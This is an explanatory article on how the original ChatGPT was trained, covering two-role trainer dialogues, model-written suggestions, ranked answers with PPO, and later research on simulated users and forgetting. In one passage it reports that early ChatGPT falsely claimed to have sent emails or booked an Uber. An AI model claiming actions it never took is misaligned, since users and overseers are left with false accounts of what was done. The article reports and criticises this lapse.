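# How the original ChatGPT was trained: two-role dialogues, model-written suggestions and ranked answers

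## What OpenAI disclosed, and the model it started from

The American AI company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. ChatGPT replied to messages that users typed, taking earlier messages in the conversation into account. It was built on a language model from a series that OpenAI calls GPT-3.5, a neural network that had learned to predict text. OpenAI turned this model into a conversational assistant by training it further on conversations written by paid trainers and on trainers' rankings of the model's own answers by quality. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

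OpenAI published no paper on ChatGPT. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2022) described the training in two paragraphs and did not give the amount of data or the size of any model. The post describes ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a set of instruction-following models from earlier that year, and attributes both to the same methods, "with slight differences in the data collection setup". The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives dataset sizes, loss functions and measurements. Much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT's training comes from what OpenAI disclosed about InstructGPT.

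### What a base model does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, engineers run the network over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training drives down the loss

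$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; if it gave one in a hundred, the token adds about 4.6. The example in OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) is the unfinished sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Filling that blank takes some grammar and a little knowledge of directions. Over billions of sentences the same pressure produces grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, and also the biases of the text.

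A network that has had only this training is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The training loss does not favour helpful continuations. On the web, a question about the capital of Peru might open a forum thread or appear in the middle of a quiz, and in a quiz the most likely next line is another question. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that base models "basically do autocomplete", and that a user had to set up a good prompt with some examples to get an answer. Users typically wrote out a few questions with their answers and put the new question last, so that an answer was the likely continuation.

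Adding a suitable opening text made GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, better at following instructions, but InstructGPT kept most of its advantage. Two members of the InstructGPT team spent an hour each competing to find the best such text. At the largest model size, trainers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when GPT-3 had no opening text, and 71% of the time when it had one.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the same network on a much smaller and more deliberate set of examples, or towards a different objective. It changes which continuations the model tends to produce, and adds little knowledge. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and says it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement of ChatGPT's successor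 model, reported that RLHF did not improve exam scores and, without active effort, lowered them. Neither statement is about GPT-3.5, but that model came between the two and probably behaved similarly.

Schulman gave Patel two examples of how far a little fine-tuning can reach. A model fine-tuned only on English conversations also behaves like an assistant in Spanish. And early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, which they had no means of doing; something like 30 examples explaining the limitation, mixed in with everything else, were enough to correct it across many abilities that the examples did not mention. (The number is from memory, as Schulman made clear.)

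### The recipe in the launch post

OpenAI's account of the training, in order, is this:

1. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help them compose. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, which it had converted into dialogue form, and trained an initial model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
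2. Trainers talked to the resulting chatbot. OpenAI picked a model-written message at random from those conversations, sampled several alternative completions (other answers the model might have given at that point), and had trainers rank them. The rankings served to train a reward model, a separate network that gives an answer a single score.
3. OpenAI fine-tuned the chatbot to earn higher scores from the reward model, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model.

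OpenAI ends the description by saying that it "performed several iterations of this process". This probably refers to the second and third steps, the two that Ouyang and colleagues describe as repeatable, but it could also mean all three.

The launch post also compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question about when Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and described Columbus as very excited. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. One hand-picked sample is weak evidence of how the models differ in general, and OpenAI gave no measurements alongside it. OpenAI said more about ChatGPT's faults, which included wrong answers that sounded plausible, sensitivity to small changes in phrasing, and long-windedness. It attributed the long-windedness partly to trainers' preference for longer answers.

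### Where the recipe came from

Steps 2 and 3 build on earlier work on games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next, to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that measures success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the problem that this number can be hard to define. An Atari game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody has a good formula for a backflip. A person cannot easily demonstrate a backflip with a robot's joints either, but anyone can recognise a better attempt.

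So the researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each judgement took three to five seconds. One network learned to predict these judgements. Its predictions served as the missing reward, which a second network, the policy, learned to maximise. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot the backflip.

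When reinforcement learning is applied to a language model, the policy is the model itself, the observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is the reward model's score, which in InstructGPT's training was given once, when the answer was complete.

OpenAI researchers adapted the method to text in stages. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, collected human choices between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on those choices and used PPO to optimise the summariser against it. They too could repeat the cycle. This cycle, used here for one narrow task, is also the second half of ChatGPT's recipe. InstructGPT extended it to almost anything customers typed into OpenAI's API, the interface outside developers use to access its models.

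ChatGPT's other ancestor was *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to browse the web using text commands (search, follow a link, quote a passage) and then write an answer with references. The team collected about 6,000 human demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and tried the same chain of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and PPO. WebGPT handled each question separately. Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, told Patel that question answering "really wants to be in a chat", because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model should sometimes ask what an ambiguous question means. After the first version, it was clear to the team that the next one should be conversational. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, but OpenAI conceded at launch that its models usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking for clarification.

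The launch post credits researchers from both of the projects ChatGPT descends from, WebGPT and InstructGPT. Schulman, Christina Kim and Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the WebGPT paper, are among the first four names, and Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike of the InstructGPT paper are listed further down.

### From GPT-3.5 to the release

GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, according to both Schulman and the launch post. OpenAI had rebuilt its training software and, in the GPT-4 announcement, described GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system. Schulman's team spent most of the year building its chat assistant on top of this model. They soon noticed that the assistant was good at helping with code. Early versions could browse the web, like WebGPT, but the team came to emphasize browsing less because the model already contained so much information.

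GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort at the time was instruction following, which produced the models that paying customers used and the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. According to Schulman, those versions were sometimes amazing and sometimes unhinged, and people forgot about chat for a while. The chat team kept working and eventually combined the instruction data with the chat data, which is consistent with the mixing described in step 1 of the launch post.

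Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in an interview that 30 or 40 friends and family had the chat model before the public did, and that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Nobody at OpenAI was very excited either, since the company already had a much stronger model.

Most of this chronology comes from one person's recollection, though that person ran the project. The August date has some support from the GPT-4 announcement of March 2023, in which OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning that model.

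### Which GPT-3.5, and which InstructGPT

According to the launch post, ChatGPT was fine-tuned from "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series", which leaves open which one. OpenAI kept an index of its models for researchers, since taken down but archived, and it was only through this index that the name GPT-3.5 became public at all. Until then, developers using text-davinci-002 had no way of knowing that it was no longer a GPT-3 model. The names that matter are these:

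| Name in the API | Family | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | Base model, 175 billion parameters |
| davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned to follow instructions |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Base model for code and text |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | code-davinci-002 after supervised fine-tuning on instructions |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Instruction-following model trained with PPO |
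| gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5 | Chat model, offered to developers from March 2023 |

ChatGPT most likely started from code-davinci-002 or an unreleased relative of it. Schulman described a model strong in both language and code, and a recipe that begins with supervised fine-tuning would normally start from a base model. The models in the last two rows are ruled out because neither existed in early 2022. But text-davinci-002 would also fit the wording of the launch post, so this is an inference.

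The name "InstructGPT" is even more ambiguous. In the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, it means GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters that went through all three steps, including PPO. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API in January 2022, it noted in a footnote to the announcement that the deployed models were "updated versions", trained on the same human feedback but with a slightly different method. In its index, OpenAI later applied the name to text-davinci-002 as well, which had a different base model and was trained without PPO. A result for "InstructGPT" may therefore concern any of several systems. The same confusion leads people to attribute GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to ChatGPT, as they often do.

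Nobody outside OpenAI can now settle such questions by running the old models side by side. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw older models, including text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, on 4 January 2024. It continued to offer developers base models, which its *davinci-002* page describes as "not trained with instruction following".

### What the launch post leaves out

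Anyone who wanted to rebuild ChatGPT from the launch post would have to guess at the following:

- how many conversations the trainers wrote, and how many answers they ranked
- how many parameters the chatbot had
- how the suggestions reached the trainers, which model wrote them, and how often trainers used them unchanged
- how large the reward model was
- the settings for PPO, including any penalty for drifting away from the supervised model
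- how many iterations "several" was

OpenAI gave no reason for these gaps, but it did explain why it withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method. The GPT-4 technical report, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *As OpenAI releases GPT-4, Microsoft details Azure AI infrastructure behind it*, cites competition and safety.

The InstructGPT paper fills most of the gaps by analogy, but the analogy may not hold everywhere, so it matters where each claim about ChatGPT comes from. A claim is *disclosed* if OpenAI, or Schulman as head of the project, has made it about ChatGPT itself, as with the use of PPO. It is *documented for InstructGPT* if the InstructGPT paper reports it for its own models, as with the reward model of 6 billion parameters. It is *inferred* if applying it to ChatGPT takes a further step of reasoning. For example, it is only a reasonable guess that ChatGPT's reward model was also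 smaller than the chatbot it scored. The model-written suggestions are the hardest case because they belong to the part of the procedure that OpenAI changed for ChatGPT, where the InstructGPT paper is least helpful.

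## Conversations in which one trainer wrote both the user and the assistant

OpenAI already had demonstrations from InstructGPT, but each was typically one answer that a trainer had written to one instruction. For a chatbot it wanted whole conversations, and it had not yet released a chatbot whose users could supply them. So trainers invented the conversations, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages.

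### Writing a conversation alone

OpenAI never published the instructions it gave these trainers, so the order of steps described here is an inference. The trainer invents a user who wants something and writes that user's opening message. The trainer then writes the reply an ideal assistant would give, perhaps starting from a model-written suggestion. Because the next user message has to follow from that reply, the trainer rereads the conversation from the user's point of view before writing it. The trainer keeps alternating between the two roles until the user has what they wanted.

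Suppose the invented user is a beginner whose bread did not rise. As the user, the trainer writes that the loaf came out flat after they mixed in a sachet of instant yeast and left the dough for an hour, and asks whether more salt would help next time. As the assistant, the trainer replies that more salt would make things worse because it slows yeast down, suggests dissolving the yeast in warm water first, and asks how warm the kitchen was. As the user, the trainer objects that instant yeast doesn't need dissolving and adds that the kitchen was at about 16 degrees. As the assistant, the trainer then concedes the point about the yeast, explains that an hour is too short for dough in such a cold room, and recommends finding a warmer spot or waiting until the dough has doubled in size, which could take three hours.

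The last reply combines the hour from the first message with the temperature from the third, so a model that learns to reproduce it has to use the whole conversation, not only the latest message. A single answer could also have ended with the question about the kitchen, but only the continuation shows why the assistant asked it. The assistant can admit an error only if it made one earlier in the conversation. A trainer can correct the false belief about salt in one answer to one instruction, but a conversation also lets the user argue back.

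To show the assistant admitting a mistake, the trainer first had to write the bad advice about dissolving the yeast. If the chatbot is trained to imitate every assistant message, it learns the mistake along with the apology. Engineers can leave the flawed message out of the training loss, or trainers can have the assistant make a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong. It is unknown whether OpenAI did either.

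In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), a member of OpenAI's team described some of what the company wanted from the conversations. Much of it carried over from InstructGPT, such as that the model should be helpful, truthful and nontoxic. In dialogue, the assistant should also ask a follow-up question if the request isn't clear, make clear that it is an AI system, not claim an identity or abilities it lacks, and write a refusal when a user asks for something it is not supposed to do.

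One of the sample conversations in OpenAI's launch post shows the finished chatbot doing some of this. A user pasted in code that wasn't working, and ChatGPT asked what the code should do and whether this was all of it. The user answered that it was only a part and suspected "the channel", a device for passing data between parts of the program. ChatGPT took up the suggestion, but its diagnosis was wrong. It suggested that the program never closed the channel, although the pasted code has a line that closes it. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT usually guessed what users meant instead of asking, so the sample makes it seem more likely to ask than it was.

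### A task that trainers understood

Schulman gave Patel another reason for preferring conversations. He described the instruction-following models' task as "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way", and thought it confused both the model and the people producing the data. If the text is half a short story followed by a question about the plot, one trainer might answer the question while another continues the story, and a model trained on both learns a mixture. With chat, Schulman said, people already had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like. He thought this gave the model a more coherent personality and made sensible behaviour easier to get.

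This is one person's explanation, and OpenAI published no experiment in which the same trainers produced both kinds of data. A rough comparison is possible with another instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT (probably text-davinci-003). Schulman said it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT inside a chat interface. It was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and about its own limitations. This difference fits his argument, but the two models may have differed in other ways too.

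The assistant was useful partly because of the trainers' idea of a helpful robot, not just because of the chat format. Google had already described two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman had the impression from the published examples that they mostly took on personas for fun.

### Other ways to collect conversations

Researchers were using one-person conversations before OpenAI did. Krause, Damonte and colleagues introduced what they called self-dialogues in *Edina* (2017), while building a chatbot at the University of Edinburgh for an Amazon competition. They had first tried pairing up workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but this was slow because both workers had to be connected at the same time. So they asked single workers to write both parts of a chat about films, music or sport. They collected 24,283 of these from 2,717 workers for about $18,000,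 or 74 cents each. The chats were more than strings of questions and answers, because a single message often responded to the previous one and then moved the conversation on. Workers were also able to give the two speakers different points of view.

*Talking to myself* (Fainberg, Krause and colleagues, 2018) compared the self-dialogues with 618 chats between two workers. The median self-dialogue took 6.5 minutes, while the median two-person chat took 14.9 minutes and required paying two people. About 32% of the two-person chats were incomplete. In another 35%, one worker dropped out and the other finished by imagining the rest, so these were partly self-dialogues too. After reading the data, but without a blind test, the researchers judged the self-dialogues better overall, because many pairs got stuck on clarifications or included someone with nothing to say about the topic. Some of the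 stuck conversations might still have been useful for an assistant that has to cope with misunderstandings.

A more elaborate alternative is the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a user believes they are talking to a machine while a hidden person produces its replies. *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) used both methods for the same six errands, such as ordering pizza and booking cinema tickets. In the Wizard-of-Oz version, crowdworkers spoke their requests, staff with two hours of training typed the answers, and a speech synthesiser read them out. This produced 5,507 conversations. The team also collected 7,708 written self-dialogues, at roughly a sixth of the cost per conversation.

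Workers writing alone could produce mishaps on request. In one example, the user wants to see two films and finds suitable showings of both sold out. But Byrne and colleagues never saw the self-dialogues produce the misunderstandings that sometimes frustrated real pairs, and the self-dialogues also lacked the hesitations and more complex errors of two people talking. The self-dialogues had a larger vocabulary, with 17,275 distinct words in 5,000 conversations, against 13,490 in the same number of two-person conversations. They were also much harder for a language model to predict, with a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) of 16.3 against 6.4. Part of that difference probably comes from the hidden staff, who handled the same few errands for hours a day and must have repeated themselves a lot. Still, the result counts against the idea that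 people writing alone produce monotonous data.

OpenAssistant was an open-source attempt to gather the kind of data that companies kept private, and its volunteers wrote the user and assistant roles as separate tasks. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where a volunteer might write an opening message or reply to someone's message as either the assistant or the user. Several people could answer the same message, so each conversation branched into a tree, and any path down from the opening message reads as a conversation. The person who wrote the user's follow-up did not have to be the person who wrote the answer before it. The guidelines encouraged variety in the user's role, including changes of mind and of subject.

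More than 13,500 volunteers took part, and the dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote so many opening messages that the organisers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contained only an opening message and 10,968 were complete. The writers were unrepresentative of the public even though the roles were separated: 89% identified as male, the median age was 26, and a small group of enthusiasts wrote a large share of the messages.

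In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers write only the user's side. A language model generated two replies to each message, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The team gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness this way, at around four per conversation, and 44,000 more from workers who tried to provoke harmful replies. Workers didn't have to write ideal answers, and their surprise or annoyance at a reply could be genuine because they didn't know what the model would say. The method needs a model that can already hold a useful conversation, and Anthropic began with one that imitated example conversations with an assistant. OpenAI had such a model after its first training step, and from then on its trainers also talked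 to the chatbot.

Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose conversations between a user and a high-quality assistant, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' replies with those of their best model. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time. The researchers warned that this may not carry over to real-world tasks, but it suggests that by 2022 crowdworkers no longer clearly preferred skilled writers' replies to those of a model trained on people's choices.

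### How an invented user differs from a real one

A trainer who writes both sides knows what the assistant will say next, so the user they write can be more helpful than a real one. If the user wants to know why their bread is flat, the trainer might have them mention the type of yeast and the rising time at once, then give the kitchen temperature when the assistant asks for it. A real beginner might type "bread flat why" and leave without answering the question about the kitchen.

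OpenAI has not released its trainers' conversations, so nobody outside can compare them with real ones. The nearest substitute is to compare other invented messages with logs of real use. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published a million conversations that visitors to their website had with 25 models. The visitors' messages averaged 69.5 tokens. In Anthropic's data, where the users were crowdworkers, the average was 18.9. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, collected another million, and compared them with other datasets:

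| Dataset | Who wrote the user's messages | Average tokens per user message | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 0.01% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33 | 0.53% |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 0.00% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who chose to share | 94 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free website | 70 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free, anonymous chatbot | 296 | 6.05% |

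Message length is a poor test of whether users invented their requests. Dolly's experts wrote longer messages than the LMSYS visitors did, and WildChat's average has a standard deviation of more than 1,600 tokens, so some very long messages are raising it. Toxicity separates the last two rows from the rest more clearly, but other factors affect it too. OpenAssistant's moderators deleted offensive messages, and people rarely share conversations that embarrass them, so ShareGPT's messages look tame even though its users were real. An anonymous free service probably attracts more than its share of people with something to hide. How a team recruits and filters its users seems to matter at least as much as whether they invent their requests.

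The WildChat logs are more informative about the form of conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points to ambiguous requests and switches between languages among the prompts. Only about 41% of the conversations go beyond a single exchange.

A more direct test is to have a model play the user. Researchers often do this by telling an assistant model to act as the user. This is an exaggerated version of one trainer writing both roles, because the model playing the user has been trained so thoroughly as an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with UserLM-8b, a model they trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer.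 OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise started answering its own question, while UserLM-8b stayed in its role 94% of the time. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation at the right point.

The researchers then had each simulator present maths and programming problems to GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But part of the drop may be because UserLM-8b is a small model that conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands of its own far more often.

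*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason for caution about simulated users. It compared 31 of them with 451 people who acted as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM-8b, which was trained on real chat logs, scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, so that training did not carry over to customer service. The simulators were generally too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tried something else without objecting, whereas people would push back.

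The people in that study were also playing a role, each with a written brief describing a customer and a goal, but they still came across as less tidy than the models. This is mildly encouraging for the use of human trainers because it suggests that pretending to be a user is not the main problem. However, OpenAI's trainers also wrote the assistant's replies, which the people in the study did not do.

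*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether an unrealistic simulated user makes for a worse assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model beat the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, even though its scores had risen during training. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users beat the original 58.1% of the time. In a separate automatic test, the two copies differed most in creative writing, and the difference was not statistically significant in maths or coding, where an answer is more often simply right or wrong.

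One of their variants resembles ChatGPT's data. It took the opening message from a real user and left the follow-ups to the role-playing model. On the automatic test, the assistant trained this way beat the original 59.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% when the role-playing model wrote everything and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. Real openings closed about a third of the gap. OpenAI also had some real openings, because the InstructGPT dataset included requests from customers. If the result carries over from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to ChatGPT's imitation training, the weak point in ChatGPT's demonstrations was probably the invented users' messages after the first.

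Instructions to trainers can help a little. For *Doc2Bot* (2022), a dataset of conversations about documents, one writer also played both roles. The researchers encouraged writers to make the user's questions vague so that the assistant would have a reason to ask for clarification, but the writer still knew what the user meant. OpenAI may have given its trainers similar advice, since it wanted the assistant to ask follow-up questions.

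### Who writes the conversations now

Models now do much of this writing. Naous and colleagues describe synthetic data as the typical material for training assistants. The WildChat logs are partly synthetic, since real people wrote the user messages and ChatGPT wrote the replies. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the raw logs, with ChatGPT's replies as the demonstrations. Their model scored 6.35 out of 10 on a standard chat test, slightly above the 6.26 of Llama 2's own chat version, but it did worse on the second question of each conversation.

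In some of the newest research, the assistant learns from rewards for its own replies instead of imitating written ones. In *MIMESIS* (2026), researchers train a simulator on human conversations, freeze it, and use it to write the user's messages while the assistant trains. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a similar setup in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generates each user's goal. Researchers also study the simulated user itself. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), they first fine-tune a model to imitate users, then reward it both for sticking to its assigned goal and for sounding like a person.

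People still do some of this work. Yiwen Lu of the New York Times interviewed Chelsea Becker, a flight attendant on unpaid leave who spent a few hours a day talking to a chatbot for a company called Data Annotation Tech. She earned $20 to $40 an hour. The large AI companies mostly don't disclose how they now divide the writing between people like Becker and their own models.

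## Model-written suggestions offered to the trainers

OpenAI disclosed in a single sentence of the launch post that the trainers who wrote ChatGPT's conversations had "access to model-written suggestions to help them compose their responses".

That sentence could describe several arrangements. A trainer might see a complete draft of the assistant's next message and accept or correct it. The software might offer three or four drafts to choose from, or finish sentences as the trainer typed, like predictive text in an email program. Presumably trainers could also ignore the suggestions, since "access" sounds optional. OpenAI did not disclose which arrangement it used, or whether trainers also got suggestions for user messages. The word "responses" suggests the assistant's messages, because the same post uses it for the answers that trainers ranked, but it could also include what trainers wrote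 when replying as the user.

How trainers use the suggestions affects what the chatbot learns to imitate. If a trainer accepts a draft unchanged, the text is entirely model-written, and the trainer has only judged it good enough. If the trainer edits the draft, the text is partly the model's and partly the trainer's. Choosing among several drafts also produces a comparison, much like those OpenAI collected in its second step. An ignored draft may add no wording to the text, though it could still have given the trainer an idea.

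OpenAI had probably trained models on model-written text before ChatGPT. Scale, a company that supplies training data, wrote in a blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* that text-davinci-002 learned from human demonstrations and "highly scored model samples". Those samples resemble suggestions that a trainer accepts unchanged.

### Saving the trainers' time

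The obvious reason to offer suggestions is to save time, since correcting a decent draft is usually quicker than writing several paragraphs from scratch. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States wrote four short texts in English, such as a paragraph about their favourite food and an email asking their boss for leave. As they typed, 65 of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. Indian participants averaged 180 seconds per text with suggestions and 278 without. Americans averaged 161 seconds with suggestions and 232 without.

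Suggestions do not always save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers assign topic labels to quotes from community discussions. Those who saw labels proposed by GPT-4 spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, while those without suggestions spent 54. Some of the difference may be because the first group also had to answer a question about whether the suggestions were any good. Choosing a label also takes almost no typing, so a suggestion could save little time. A trainer who had to check every claim in a long draft might not have saved much time either.

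### Keeping demonstrations within the model's reach

Schulman gave a less obvious reason for working from model-written drafts, although he wasn't describing OpenAI's own trainers. Patel had asked him whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with one round of training on purely human-written text. Without reinforcement learning, they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs. Even very good human writing is hard for a model to fit, he explained, because it might not be something the model is capable of producing. (The published transcript has "might be", evidently a slip.)

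An invented example shows what "hard to fit" means. In the conversation about bread, the assistant has to explain that dough in a cold kitchen needs three hours. One trainer, working alone, writes "Chilly dough wants three hours". Another gets the draft "Cold dough needs two hours" and changes "two" to "three". Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training. With made-up probabilities, and counting every word as one token, the two sentences compare like this:

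| Written alone | Probability | Loss | Edited draft | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilly | 0.001 | 6.9 | Cold | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| dough | 0.5 | 0.7 | dough | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| wants | 0.01 | 4.6 | needs | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| three | 0.1 | 2.3 | three | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| hours | 0.8 | 0.2 | hours | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | **14.7** | | | **4.9** |

Both sentences contain the same correction, "three", which adds 2.3 to the loss. That is almost half of the total for the edited draft but only about a sixth for the sentence written from scratch, where most of the loss comes from "chilly" and "wants", which are matters of taste. Training on many such sentences teaches the model the trainers' vocabulary as well as their knowledge. This can be useful, because if OpenAI wanted answers in a different style from the model's own, somebody had to write words to which the model gave a low probability.

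If trainers only accept or reject drafts, it is possible to calculate how far the accepted ones are from the model's usual output. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $q$ over answers and the model's own distribution $p$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

This is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $q$ puts more probability on answers that are rare under $p$. Suppose a trainer would accept a share $a$ of the model's drafts and asks for new ones until one is acceptable. Each acceptable answer then has probability $p(y)/a$, so the divergence is $\log(1/a)$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove in *RL's Razor* (2025) that no other way of producing only acceptable answers gives a smaller divergence. If the trainer accepts one draft in four, the divergence is about 1.4 nats (a nat is the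 unit for natural logarithms). If the trainer would write only one particular sentence, the divergence equals that sentence's total loss, which is 14.7 nats for "Chilly dough wants three hours" and 4.9 for the edited draft.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Staying close to the model matters partly because fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies to imitate fixed answers and others by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, then tested all of them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while the copies trained by imitation got substantially worse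 on them as they improved at the new task.

The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict the damage, and settled on the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. In a toy network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%. (This is the divergence with $p$ and $q$ swapped. The version in the formula above did almost as well in the toy network, at 93%.)

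One of their training methods sampled answers from the model and trained it only on the correct ones, which is close to what happens when trainers accept good drafts and throw the rest away. Models trained this way kept their old abilities about as well as those that also learned from their failures. Imitation also matched reinforcement learning when it used answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. So the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than where the training text comes from.

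The text also has to be recent. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran similar comparisons on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to follow instructions by imitating a larger model's answers, its score on that task rose by 25 points and its average on other tasks fell by 28. With reinforcement learning, the task score rose by 18 points and the average on other tasks fell by 3. Training on correct answers that the model had produced before training began still caused severe forgetting, but sampling new answers from it at the start of each pass through the data led to little or none. *TMS* (2026) offers an explanation. The model changes during training while a fixed set of answers does not, so those answers become less like the ones the model would currently produce.

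This fits Schulman's view that editing has to happen over several rounds. If OpenAI took all its suggestions from one early model, the edited drafts would have been close to the chatbot's own writing at the start of training and less so later. Chen and colleagues do not fully accept the explanation in *RL's Razor*, because the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Both teams agree that training on fresh samples from the model protects its old abilities, so that finding is better supported than the explanation for it.

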